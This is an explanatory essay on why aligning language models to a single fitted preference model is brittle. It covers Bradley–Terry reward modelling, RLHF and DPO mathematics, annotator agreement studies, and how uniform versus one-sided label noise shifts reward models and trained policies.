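# Why alignment to a single preference model is brittle when preference data is noisy, mixed or out of date

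## What does it mean to train a model on one fitted preference model?

A language model first learns to continue text from a large corpus that contains both good and bad advice. Nothing in this phase makes the model produce the good advice, so developers add a second phase, called post-training. A central method in post-training is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of responses and pick the better one in each pair, and developers fit a function to those choices that can score any response. Developers then train the language model to produce responses that score well, without people judging them.

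The fitted function is called the reward model, or preference model. The language model being trained is called the policy, and here it can be treated as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. The people who choose between responses are called annotators, and some projects use another language model instead. Lambert, in *Lecture 8* of his RLHF course, explains that comparisons are useful because judging is much easier than writing, and a person who could never write the better of two answers can often still identify it. Comparisons also work where no right answer exists, as with a poem or a tone of voice.

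The method uses one function to represent what people want. This is reasonable if the choices are mostly right, the people who made them want the same things, and nothing important changes between collecting the choices and using the model. Each of these conditions can fail, and the mathematics of the method determines what happens when one does.

### From choices to a score

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how the AI company Anthropic ran the procedure for an early assistant. A crowdworker typed a message, read two responses and chose the more helpful and honest one. The team largely let workers decide what "helpful" meant. The interface also recorded the strength of each preference, but the team dropped the weakest preferences and treated the rest as binary choices of equal weight, so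 every record was reduced to a prompt, two responses and one choice. The first batch held 44,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 42,000 from sessions in which workers tried to provoke harmful output and marked the worse response.

To turn choices into scores, almost everyone uses the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 as a general method for paired comparisons. (Chess ratings rest on the same formula with different units.) It reads:

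P(A preferred to B, given x) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here x is the prompt, r(x, A) is the score of response A, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The probability depends only on the difference between the two scores, called the margin. A margin of 0 gives even odds, and a margin of 2 gives the higher-scoring response about an 88% chance of being preferred. Adding the same constant to every score for a prompt leaves these probabilities unchanged, so a single score has no meaning on its own.

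The reward model is usually a copy of the language model with an extra layer that outputs one number. Training looks for the parameters that make the recorded choices most probable (maximum likelihood), which amounts to minimising this loss:

loss = − average of ln σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected))

Suppose a prompt asks how to get red wine out of a carpet. Response A is three sentences long, response B fills a page, and 70% of the labels favour A. Annotators rarely label the same pair many times, so in practice the 70% would be a share across many similar pairs that the network treats alike. If m is the margin of A over B, the loss for this pair is −0.7 ln σ(m) − 0.3 ln σ(−m). Its slope is σ(m) − 0.7, so the loss is lowest where σ(m) = 0.7, which gives m = ln(7/3), or about 0.85.

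### From a score to a policy

Next the policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm raises the probability of whatever scored well. Without a brake this can drive the policy into strange text that the reward model happens to rate highly, which is the problem of overoptimisation. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model, π₀. For each prompt the policy π should maximise:

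(average of r(x, y) over responses y drawn from π) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of ln(π/π₀) over responses sampled from the policy π. It is zero when π and π₀ are identical and grows as they become more different. β sets the penalty per unit of divergence.

This objective has an exact solution, and Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give a short derivation. The best policy, π₁, is the starting probability times the exponential of the score over β, rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one:

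π₁(y given x) = π₀(y given x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the sum of the numerators over all responses. Solving the equation for the score gives r = β ln(π₁/π₀) + β ln Z. Substituting this into the objective cancels the terms in π₀ and leaves β ln Z − β · KL(π ‖ π₁). The first term does not depend on π, and the second is never above zero and reaches zero only when π equals π₁, so π₁ is the best policy.

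Z also cancels when comparing two responses to the same prompt, so the odds of A against B are the starting odds times exp(m/β). Suppose the starting model gives A and B equal probability and β is 0.1, the default in the experiments of Rafailov and colleagues. The odds are then (7/3)^10, or about 4,800 to 1, so the policy almost never writes the long answer, even though three in ten labels were in its favor.

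The result depends heavily on β. At β = 1, the policy would reproduce the split exactly, choosing A seven times in ten. At 0.5, which Rafailov and colleagues used for summarisation, the odds favour A by 5.4 to 1. Bai and colleagues used a penalty weight of 0.001 and said the penalty might be wholly unnecessary. At that setting, the formula gives B a probability of almost zero. Real runs stop after a finite number of steps, so they may end some way short of the odds the formula gives. The result also depends on the starting odds. At β = 0.1, if the starting model had made B a thousand times likelier than A, the trained policy would favour A by only about 5 to 1.

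The Bradley–Terry model predicts choices from scores, but it does not imply that the score is the right quantity to maximise. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that there is "no good reason" to use the score directly as the reward, and say they do so because earlier work did and because it is simple. They suggest it might be better to penalise bad behaviour more heavily than the score does.

### DPO rests on the same assumption

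Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, is the method that Rafailov and colleagues built on the exact solution. They noticed that the rearranged equation, r = β ln(π₁/π₀) + β ln Z, expresses the score in terms of the policy. Since Bradley–Terry uses only the margin, and Z is the same for both responses, the awkward term cancels:

margin = β ln(π(chosen)/π₀(chosen)) − β ln(π(rejected)/π₀(rejected))

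With this margin in the loss above, the language model can train directly on the choices, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. The policy also serves as an implicit reward model. Rafailov and colleagues describe the procedure as equivalent to fitting a Bradley–Terry model after a change of variables. They prove that the new form can still represent every reward function, up to a constant for each prompt that doesn't affect the resulting policy.

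For the carpet example, DPO's loss is lowest when the margin is ln(7/3), which again means odds of 4,800 to 1 with β = 0.1 and equal starting probabilities. DPO and reinforcement learning can give different results in practice, because DPO learns from a fixed set of responses while reinforcement learning keeps sampling new ones. In the DPO experiments on summarising Reddit posts, GPT-4 judged DPO's summaries better than human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for the usual reinforcement-learning method. But both methods rely on the same assumption about how people choose, so both are affected if it is wrong.

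### Where fitted preference models sit today

Post-training no longer relies on preference models alone. Where a program can check the answer, as in maths or code, developers use verifiable rewards. For open-ended tasks, many now use rubrics, which are lists of written criteria. A language model assesses each criterion separately, and the results are added up into a score. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) notes that rubrics depend strongly on the quality of the judging model.

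The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes three kinds of reward used in the general reinforcement-learning stage of training Alibaba's Qwen3 models. Fixed rules check qualities such as format and instruction following. An earlier Qwen model grades responses against a reference answer where one exists. For queries without a reference answer, the team trained a reward model of the kind described above, which learns from human preference data to give each response a single number.

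NVIDIA's Nemotron models use preference models at several points in training. In *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), RLHF is the last stage, after supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning across many task environments. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) also has an RLHF stage, in which a large reasoning model serves as the reward model and compares every pair of responses the policy produced for a prompt. In *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), a preference-trained model picks the best of several candidate replies to use as fine-tuning data for chat, so preferences shape the policy before any reinforcement learning begins. *Nemotron 3 Nano Omni* (2026) applies the DPO loss to pairs of responses from visual tasks, but the better response in each pair is chosen based on whether its answer is correct.

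It is hard to say how far this picture extends to other laboratories. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) finds rubric-like criteria in the technical reports on Kimi K2, GLM-5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V4, but adds that developers often document these practices only in part. Lambert similarly complains that outsiders cannot check whether a finished model reflects the instructions its preference annotators received.

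*Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) contrasts preference models, which apply broadly but are opaque, with verifiable rewards, which are reliable but need an outcome that a machine can check. Preference models are therefore still used for questions whose answers nobody can look up, and people probably disagree on those questions.

### Three assumptions

The preference model r(x, y) scores a response y to a prompt x without taking into account who made the choices it was fitted to, or when. Most of what can go wrong comes from leaving out this information.

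1. **The labels follow one scoring rule, up to random error.** Rafailov and colleagues posit a hidden reward that generates the choices, and Bradley–Terry fixes the shape of the error: close calls come out almost at random, and clear ones seldom go wrong. An annotator who tires and starts picking the longer response makes errors of a different shape. The rule also has to be consistent across pairs. If A beats B by 7 to 3 and B beats C by 7 to 3, then A must beat C by 49 to 9, or about 84% of the time.
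2. **Everyone shares the rule.** The loss pools all choices as if one person had made them.
3. **Collection and use happen under the same conditions.** The prompts, the responses and the preferences themselves should be the ones on which developers fitted the reward model.

Bai and colleagues trusted their preference model's scores to predict human choices only for responses like those in the training data and for users whom the crowdworkers represented well. Within those limits, the predicted probabilities matched the actual choices very closely on held-out helpfulness comparisons, and a model fitted to helpfulness and harmlessness together was only slightly underconfident.

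Even within that project, though, the limits were tight. At an early stage, roughly 20 people had produced about 80% of the data, and the pool of workers changed over time. Each improved policy produced responses unlike those in the existing data, so the team collected new comparisons and retrained both the reward model and the policy about once a week for about five weeks.

Lambert goes further. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem lets a single number represent a person's preferences if those preferences satisfy several axioms, and he argues that essentially none of the axioms hold in RLHF. Preferences "drift during and after labeling", depend on framing, sometimes form cycles (A over B, B over C, C over A), and have many dimensions that the score reduces to one. He is probably right about the axioms, but a false assumption can still be a good approximation, as the close match on helpfulness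 data suggests, so the practical question is how much goes wrong when the assumption is a little off.

### The same 70 per cent, three times over

Return to the wine stain, where 70% of labels favour the short answer.

If everyone wants the short answer and 30% of the labels are mistakes by hurried annotators, the assistant should give the short answer every time. A low β helps in this case because it sharpens the odds to 4,800 to 1, which is about right. At β = 1, the policy would reproduce the annotators' mistakes and write the long answer three times in ten.

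Perhaps none of the labels are mistakes, and 30% of people really do want the full page. The policy then gives those people the response they like less almost every time they ask. The labels alone are not enough to determine what it should do. If the assistant can tell from the conversation or a setting which answer a person prefers, it should give them that answer. If it cannot, the short answer may still be the best single choice, unless the minority cares far more about the difference than the majority does.

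The same 70–30 split could arise if everyone wanted the long answer during the first 30% of data collection and everyone wants the short one now. The short answer is again right, because the labels favoring the long one are out of date. But if people had wanted the short answer for the first 70% of the period and the long one since, the labels would still split 70–30, and the policy would still favor the short answer by 4,800 to 1, even though every current user wants the long one.

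The fitted margin is 0.85 in all of these cases, because the loss is an average over records and does not depend on who made each record or when. More labels of the same kind would make the estimate of the margin more precise but would not reveal its cause. Finding the cause requires information that the standard record of prompt, responses and choice leaves out. If developers asked the same annotators again, slips would show up as people contradicting themselves. Stable differences between people would show up in labels sorted by annotator, and a change of taste in labels sorted by date.

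Splits of this size are also plausible. Anthropic's researchers and crowdworkers agreed on only about 63% of the comparisons that Bai and colleagues checked.

### What "brittle" means

Alignment to a single preference model is brittle if a modest violation of one of the three assumptions causes a large loss, or a loss that nobody notices. Everyone agrees that the assumptions are false, but that alone does not make the method brittle. Proportionate damage, such as a few per cent of bad labels making the assistant a few per cent worse, does not count as brittleness either.

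The formula gives some idea of where label errors could cause large losses. Suppose 45% of labels should favour A, but a fault in the data raises this to 55%. With β = 0.1 and equal starting probabilities, the policy moves from about 7 to 1 against A to about 7 to 1 in favour. If the same ten-point error turns 90% into 80%, the odds in favour of A fall from billions to one to about a million to one, a difference no user could notice. Label errors therefore change the policy's behaviour most when the labels are close to evenly split. Such an error does little harm if everyone is nearly indifferent, because the two responses are about equally good. It can do great harm if the even split hides two groups with strong and opposite wishes, and pairwise choices don't record how strong a wish is. When people disagree, the fitted ranking follows how often each response wins against the alternatives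 (its Borda score), which can differ from how much people value it on average.

Losses can go unnoticed because a reward model is usually tested for accuracy on held-out labels from the same collection. For the wine-stain prompt, a reward model that ranks A above B agrees with 70% of those labels, whether the other 30% came from hasty labeling, from a minority or from last year. It also agrees with 70% in the reversed case, where every current user gets the wrong answer.

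## How much of the disagreement in preference data is error?

Annotators often disagree about which of two responses is better because they make mistakes or want different things. Much of the disagreement also seems to come from people who have no settled view. Cleaning the data helps with mistakes but can erase real differences in preference, so it matters how much of the disagreement comes from each cause.

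### How often annotators agree

Two early OpenAI papers measured how often labellers agree. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), labellers comparing summaries agreed with each other about 72% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Rates ranged from about 65% for the weakest labellers on the hardest comparisons to about 85% for the strongest labellers on the easiest ones. Expertise did not remove the disagreement, as the researchers agreed with each other only 73% of the time on one subset. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the InstructGPT paper, reports agreement rates of 72.6% among the people who labelled its training data and 77.3% among a separate group.

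Recent agreement rates fall both above and below these. In *TaP* (2025), agreement between people was nearly 80% on 300 samples, with ties allowed. *PrivacyAlign* (2026), whose annotators judged how AI agents handle personal information, reports 78.1%. But three people judging emotional-support conversations for *AttuneBench* (2026) agreed only 57.6% of the time on average, and one pair agreed no more often than expected by chance. Agreement seems to depend more on the subject of the conversation than on the year of the study.

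Some datasets report much higher agreement, but this can reflect how the data was curated as much as how often the annotators agreed. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, report a weighted Cohen's kappa of 0.89 for NVIDIA's dataset of 40,000 comparisons. (Kappa is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, and the weighted version penalises large differences more.) They collected three to five labels per pair, kept the three that agreed most, and dropped the pair if even those were far apart. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diverging Preferences*, put the dissenting labels back into an earlier NVIDIA dataset, HelpSteer2, and found a kappa of 0.389. For MultiPref, another dataset with several labels per pair, it was 0.268. Quality checks can also raise agreement. In *HelpSteer2* (2024), agreement on helpfulness scores rose from 0.465 to 0.706 after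 the vendor's checks.

### One agreement rate, two explanations

Suppose everyone would choose the same response on reflection, and each annotator slips independently at flip rate ε. Two annotators agree when both are right or both slip:

agreement = (1 − ε)² + ε²

An agreement rate of 73% then implies an error rate ε of about 16%. But if nobody made errors and 16% of people preferred the other response, two people drawn at random would agree with the same probability, by the same formula. Adding annotators doesn't show which explanation is right. In OpenAI's summarisation data, taking the majority of three labels raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%, and both explanations predict a rise of about that size.

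Asking the same person twice helps separate error from real disagreement. Suppose 80% of people prefer A and everyone picks the wrong option by mistake 10% of the time. Then 74% of the labels favour A, and two people agree about 62% of the time. Both figures are the same if everyone prefers A and makes a mistake 26% of the time. But a person who answers the same question twice repeats the answer 82% of the time in the first case and only about 62% of the time in the second.

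### When the same person answers twice

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) includes a small test of this kind. Participants compared two responses to questions from their own ChatGPT history, only one of which drew on stored facts about them. Ten participants came back three days later and judged the same pairs without seeing their earlier answers. They preferred the same response in 51 of 75 comparisons (68%). The rate was 74% when they had originally judged one response "much better" and 59% when they had judged it "slightly better".

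If every change of mind were a random slip, 68% agreement between visits would imply a flip rate of 20%. The true rate may be lower, since participants could answer "about the same" on the second visit, and with so few people the estimate could easily be off by ten points. People contradicted themselves about as often as different people contradict each other in the OpenAI data. The tasks differ too much to subtract one rate from the other, but the result makes it hard to assume that most disagreement between people reflects stable differences in taste.

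Inattention is an obvious possible cause of inconsistent ratings, so projects use attention checks, which are items with a clear answer. The evidence so far suggests that inattention explains only part of the inconsistency. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two responses were. They gave identical responses the top score in 46 of 48 checks, so they were plainly reading. But when they saw the same pairs again in reversed order, they repeated their exact rating of overall similarity in only 16 of 24 cases, though most of the changes were small.

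*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) offers another explanation, drawn from survey research. People asked about something they have no opinion on will usually answer anyway. Political scientists call these answers non-attitudes. On harder questions, people may construct a preference on the spot from whatever consideration is on their mind. The researchers looked for both in PRISM, a dataset in which 1,500 people rated chatbot responses on a 100-point scale. They found 44 cases in which the same person gave an identical prompt and response ratings at least 15 points apart. They classed 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as failures of the task, such as careless reading, and 1 as a real view that had not yet settled.

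One annotator rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. Another rated a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 on one occasion and 54 on another, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. The greeting ratings carry no information, but they are hard to call errors because careful reflection wouldn't produce a firm preference either. It's unclear how much this inconsistency affects pairwise choices, because a person whose ratings drift by 30 points may still pick the same response from a pair.

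Inconsistency in annotators' ratings does not always average out. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a prompt is, Ghafouri and colleagues found that less consistent annotators rated harm about 13 points lower than more consistent ones. Removing the less consistent group changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Part of the gap in ratings could be a ceiling effect, because someone who rates almost everything near 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Even so, a developer who drops inconsistent annotators may also change which opinions the data represents.

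### Errors that annotators share

Asking annotators the same question twice catches only the errors they don't repeat. An annotator who always picks the longer response without reading it will make the same choice again, and two such annotators will agree with each other, so a shared bias raises both consistency and agreement.

AI judges are the clearest case of labels that are consistent but not necessarily accurate. In *TaP*, language models agreed with each other more than 90% of the time, well above the rate for people. Wang and colleagues note that GPT-4, which labelled the UltraFeedback dataset, gets only 86% of comparisons right on RewardBench, a test set for reward models, and favours responses like its own. Zhang and colleagues found that an AI judge picked a winner in 73.8% of the MultiPref pairs that divided people and in 73.1% of those on which people agreed. When people were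 split between a response that complied with a request and one that refused, the judge chose the compliant one 68% of the time and the refusal 18%.

People sometimes agree so closely that a judge whose ratings differ greatly from theirs is probably wrong. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), for example, nine people rated 300 responses, and their ratings correlated at 0.967 on average.

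### What the Cleanlab figures measure

*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses the software library Cleanlab to estimate the share of bad labels in five datasets. Cleanlab flags an example when a classifier that was not trained on it confidently predicts a different label from the recorded one.

| Dataset | Who labelled it | Share flagged |
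|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and AI | 1.4% |
| HelpSteer | People | 3.6% |
| UltraFeedback | AI | 6.1% |
| HH-RLHF | People | 39.0% |
| SHP | People | 47.8% |

HH-RLHF is Anthropic's public set of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, and SHP takes its preferences from online forums. If the last two figures were read as flip rates, they would be alarming, because labels with a 48% flip rate would be barely better than coin flips.

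Pan and colleagues' estimates probably aren't flip rates, because they work with single responses labelled good or bad, whereas preference data consists of pairs. For the three datasets with low figures, they explain in their appendix that each response came with a numerical score and that they counted scores above the median as good. They don't explain how they converted HH-RLHF and SHP, and the part of the appendix that covers the estimates only names the library. The natural conversion would label every chosen response good and every rejected one bad. That would give two samples per comparison, which fits their count of 321,600 samples in HH-RLHF, nearly twice the 169,352 comparisons listed in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025).

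This conversion produces apparent errors even in perfect data. Suppose responses vary evenly in quality from 0 to 1, developers pair them at random, and annotators always choose the better one. A response of quality 0.7 then gets the label "good" 70% of the time and "bad" the other 30%, when its partner is better. A classifier that sees one response at a time does best by guessing "good" for everything above 0.5 and "bad" for everything below, but it will still contradict a quarter of the labels, although no annotator made a mistake. Cleanlab would flag somewhat fewer because it also requires the classifier to be confident. The harder it is to predict a label from a single response, the closer the flagged share comes to one half, and in SHP it is nearly one half.

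Anthropic's researchers agreed with its crowdworkers 63% of the time, which also suggests that a flip rate of 39% is too high. If the crowdworkers were wrong in every disagreement, the flip rate would be 37%. If both groups erred equally often, it would be about 25%, and any real difference of taste would lower it further.

The low figures, by contrast, may understate the error, because a classifier trained on biased labels learns the bias and does not flag those labels as errors. UltraFeedback's 6.1% mostly indicates that GPT-4's scores are predictable, and GPT-4 could still be wrong more often than that.

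### What annotators disagree about

Zhang and colleagues examined the disagreement more directly by reading the contested pairs. MultiPref has four labels for each of about 10,000 pairs. In HelpSteer2, three to five people scored both responses in each of about 12,000 pairs. The team counted a pair as diverging if annotators preferred different responses and at least one of them had more than a slight preference. 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs diverged. In 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs, each response had at least one annotator who strongly preferred it.

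The team built a list of ten causes from 100 diverging pairs in each dataset. Three of the researchers then applied it to 50 new pairs from each and agreed moderately well (kappa of 0.59 and 0.58). A pair can have several causes, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
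| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Prompt open to several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Safety concerns | 16% | 0% |
| What the model is able to do | 4% | 4% |
| One response complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Two different kinds of refusal | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

Given the underspecified prompt "Pretend you are a postgresql server", for example, one model introduced itself as a database and the other printed a command prompt, and both readings are sensible. Zhang and colleagues conclude that over 75% of disagreements involve factors such as style or an unclear prompt, and that individual taste explains more disagreements than annotator error does. Even the last row concerns mistakes in the responses, which some annotators missed and others may have noticed but thought minor.

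This evidence shows what contested pairs look like better than it shows why each person chose as they did. The researchers inferred the causes from the text and had no category for carelessness. If an annotator picked at random between a long answer and a short one, the pair would still look like a dispute about length. Annotators' written reasons don't resolve this. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), only 5.9% of these reasons mentioned stylistic factors such as politeness, but the analysis counted verbosity separately and the guidelines had told annotators to focus on substance. The share of disagreement due to taste is therefore uncertain, though random clicking would have to be very common to explain why so many annotators gave strong preferences in opposite directions.

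Zhang and colleagues then tested whether reward models can distinguish contested pairs from agreed ones. In theory, a model should score two responses almost equally when people are evenly split between them. The researchers trained a model on the combined HelpSteer2 scores and tested it on new pairs. Its scores for the two responses differed by 1.57 points on average where people agreed and by 1.34 where they were strongly divided. The researchers also measured how often a contested pair gets a smaller score difference than an agreed one, where 50% is chance. The rate for Bradley–Terry reward models was 46% on MultiPref and 48% on HelpSteer2. Training on every individual label instead of the majority vote made little difference (44% and 49%). The models probably failed because each pair has only a few labels, so they would have had to learn from the text alone which pairs divide people.

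### More than one acceptable answer

A forced choice also creates disagreement where people are content with either response. Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) removed the forced choice in *Hidden Consensus*. They recruited Malaysians from several ethnic groups and showed them prompts based on local online discussions, each with three AI responses. Participants marked each response as acceptable or not, so they could accept all three or none. The final data covers 20 people and 107 prompts, with three people judging the responses to each prompt.

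On 79% of the prompts, at least two responses were each approved by two or more of the three judges. Keeping only the most popular response would discard answers that most judges approved. On 41% of the prompts, no single response was the most popular. Some rejected alternatives reflect a coherent point of view. Asked when Malaysia became independent, a person might reasonably say 1957, when Malaya did, or 1963, when the present federation formed.

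The 79% figure is close to what chance would give. Participants accepted 65% of all responses, and if each of them had accepted each response at random with that probability, about 80% of prompts would have had two or more majority-approved answers. When all three judges must approve, the share falls to 21.5%, again close to chance (18%). The 79% therefore follows from people finding most of the answers acceptable. This matters for preference data because when someone finds both responses acceptable but has to choose one, the label records a preference that the person hardly has, and the next annotator may well choose the other.

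*DyMT-ESB* (2026) reports a similar result for a different task, labelling social bias in conversations. The majority label from human annotators matched an AI judge's label in 79% of cases. When annotators reviewed the mismatches to decide whether the judge's label was acceptable, agreement rose to 97%. They had read the judge's reasoning by then, which probably swayed some of them.

### Data that can separate error from disagreement

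Most of this uncertainty comes from how projects collect the data, and several changes would reduce it.

Having the same person label a pair twice directly measures how often their choice changes. This works best after a delay and with the two responses in reversed order, so that the person doesn't repeat a choice because of memory or position. Labels from several people show how they split on a pair, and combining these with repeat labels allows the comparison in the 82% and 62% example above. None of these studies measured both how often people contradict themselves and how often they disagree with each other on the same pairs of chatbot responses, so nobody can yet say what share of the disagreement is error.

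Annotator identities let a developer check whether someone who prefers the short answer on one prompt prefers it on others. A stable pattern rules out random slips, but it could still come from a lazy habit or a different reading of the question. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that if one annotator takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean comforting, both will be consistent. To catch this, developers have to ask annotators how they understood the instructions. A trusted reference set helps catch careless habits. *Play Favorites* (2025), for example, describes a second, more expert team that relabelled 210 random examples.

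A "both fine" option means that raters with no preference don't have to pick one response over the other. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* offered this option, and 148 of the 821 judgments it kept were ties.

The widely used datasets lack much of the information needed to tell how much disagreement is error. HH-RLHF has one annotator per prompt and no annotator identities. PRISM has identities but also only one annotator per prompt. Community Alignment, the dataset introduced in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, is better. It has identities for 3,603 people and at least ten annotators on each of 2,582 prompts, although annotators had to choose one of four responses. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) notes that in many open datasets each annotator rates a different set of responses, so there are no overlapping ratings to compare. HelpSteer3-Preference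 has overlapping ratings, but its curation discards the sharpest disagreements, and its scale has an option for "neither response is valid" but none for two good responses.

Repeat judgments are even rarer. Ghafouri and colleagues chose PRISM and PluriHarms because the more popular datasets almost never have the same person judge the same output twice. Since testing every label would cost too much, they suggest repeating a small subset. Five hundred repeated comparisons, spread over many people, would be enough to estimate a self-agreement rate near 68% to within about four percentage points.

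## What does label noise do to the reward model and the policy?

The damage from wrong labels depends on how many there are and which ones are wrong. If mistakes fall equally on both responses, the reward model becomes less confident but usually keeps the right ranking. If they favour one response, far fewer mistakes can reverse the ranking, and the policy will usually give the worse answer as a result.

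### When every label is equally likely to flip

Suppose a share p of annotators would choose response A over response B on careful reflection, and each label flips with probability ε, whichever response the annotator meant to choose. A label favours A if the annotator preferred A and didn't slip, or preferred B and did:

observed share = (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p) = ε + (1 − 2ε)p

If a share p of labels would favour a response without noise, and noise flips each label with probability ε, the observed share differs from one half by (1 − 2ε)(p − ½). Flips therefore shrink every share's distance from one half by the same factor. At a flip rate of 20%, a true share of 90% appears as 74%, and 60% appears as 56%. The majority preference stays the same as long as ε is below one half, and at one half the labels carry no information.

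Margins also shrink, and larger ones shrink proportionally more. In the same example, the margin for the 90% pair falls by more than half, from 2.20 to 1.05, while the margin for the 60% pair falls by about 40%, from 0.41 to 0.24. Because no observed share can exceed 1 − ε, no margin can exceed ln((1 − ε)/ε), which is 1.39 at a 20% flip rate.

This ceiling means noisy labels no longer fit the Bradley–Terry model exactly. If A beats B by a margin of 2 and B beats C by 2, then A should beat C by 4. With 20% flips, the observed margins are 0.99, 0.99 and 1.32, and no set of scores reproduces all three. The ranking stays the same if every pair gets the same number of labels, because the fitted scores then rank responses by their total wins, and uniform flips pull the totals closer together without changing their order.

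For the policy, halving a margin has the same effect as doubling β, so a developer who notices can partly compensate by lowering β.

### When the errors favour one response

Real mistakes are often biased toward one kind of answer. For example, a hurried annotator who always picks the longer answer makes mistakes only when the shorter one is better.

Suppose 60% of people prefer a short, correct answer to a longer one. The starting model is equally likely to write either, and β is 0.1.

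| Errors in the labels | Labels favouring the short answer | How often the policy gives it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 98% |
| 30% of all labels flip | 54% | 83% |
| 30% of those who prefer the short answer mark the long one | 42% | 4% |

The last case has fewer wrong labels than the one above it, 18% instead of 30%, but it does far more harm because all the errors favor the same answer. One-sided errors reverse this ranking once they affect more than a sixth of the people who prefer the short answer, or 10% of all labels. If 90% of people preferred the short answer, more than 44% of them would have to be mislabeled to reverse the ranking.

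Lowering β helps when label flips are uniform but hurts when errors are one-sided. At β = 0.05, the policy would give the short answer 96% of the time with uniform flips, but only 0.2% with one-sided errors. A developer who sees only the labels can't tell which kind of noise they contain.

### How robust are reward models to random flips?

In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) ran an early test of uniform noise. They trained reward models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters on four public datasets, swapping the chosen and rejected responses in a random share of pairs. They concluded that performance holds up until 30–40% of labels are flipped. With 30% flipped, the models kept between 78.9% and 95.4% of their peak accuracy.

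These percentages understate the loss, because random guessing already scores 50%. Shen and colleagues plot the peak accuracies without listing them, so this illustration assumes a peak of 70%. A model that keeps 95.4% of that peak scores 66.8% and loses about a sixth of its advantage over chance. A model that keeps 78.9% scores 55.2% and loses about three quarters. With a peak of 80%, the losses would be about 12% and 56% of the advantage. The results therefore show robustness in the best cases but not in the worst.

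The worst result came from Llama 2 7B on HH-RLHF. That model's chat version kept 92.7% of its peak on the same dataset, perhaps because Meta had already trained it on part of HH-RLHF.

As expected from the derivation, the reward models' predicted probabilities moved towards one half as noise increased. Accuracy misses most of this change because it depends only on which response scores higher, but the size of the margin affects the policy. On UltraFeedback, calibration improved by one measure when 30% of the labels were flipped. The average gap between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies fell from 0.183 to 0.086, probably because the models trained on the original labels were overconfident.

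Spare data also helps. Some models needed only 10–25% of HH-RLHF to reach 95% of their full accuracy, so the rest could help average out random errors. The added flips come on top of errors already in the data. If 20% of the original labels were wrong, flipping a random 30% of all labels would bring the share of wrong labels to 38%.

Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test in *Beyond Binary Preferences* with a Llama 3.1 8B reward model and HelpSteer2, whose labels run from −3 (much worse) to +3 (much better). They replaced some labels with random ones from the same scale. A random label reverses the original preference three times in seven and records a tie once in seven, so replacing half the labels reverses only about 21% of them.

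| Labels replaced | Preferences reversed | Accuracy on RewardBench | Advantage over chance lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 84.3% | 0% |
| 25% | 11% | 80.4% | 11% |
| 50% | 21% | 75.7% | 25% |
| 75% | 32% | 72.2% | 35% |

Afsharrad and colleagues describe this as graceful degradation, which is fair for the average, but the loss was uneven. With half the labels replaced, accuracy fell by only 2 points on safety questions but by more than 18 on reasoning.

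They also tried moving labels up or down by one level. Accuracy stayed between 80.8% and 84.6%, even when they moved every label. This is weak evidence about the effect of flips, because a one-level shift can turn a slight preference into a tie but can't reverse it. Accuracy on reasoning rose by almost 8 points when they shifted every label, so results probably vary a lot between training runs.

Theoretical work by Im and Li (2025), cited by Afsharrad and colleagues, also suggests that moderate noise need not prevent effective learning if the data is well structured. Whether this result applies to a real dataset depends on how its errors are distributed.

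### When flips follow a pattern in the text

Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025) tested instance-dependent noise in *When Human Preferences Flip*. They used a rule to give each pair a flip probability based on features such as response length and how predictable the text was, and reversed the label if the probability was above 0.8. All pairs of a certain kind therefore had wrong labels, with no correct labels of that kind to offset them.

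They trained Pythia-1B, a small language model, on HH_Golden, a version of Anthropic's data in which the chosen and rejected responses are easy to tell apart. The table shows how often plain DPO ranked new pairs correctly and how often an AI judge preferred the trained model's responses to the starting model's, counting ties as half a win.

| Labels flipped | Accuracy on clean pairs | Win rate against the starting model |
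|---|---|---|
| 0% | 98.9% | 87.0% |
| 10% | 93.5% | 34.1% |
| 20% | 83.5% | 30.0% |
| 30% | 73.3% | 21.1% |
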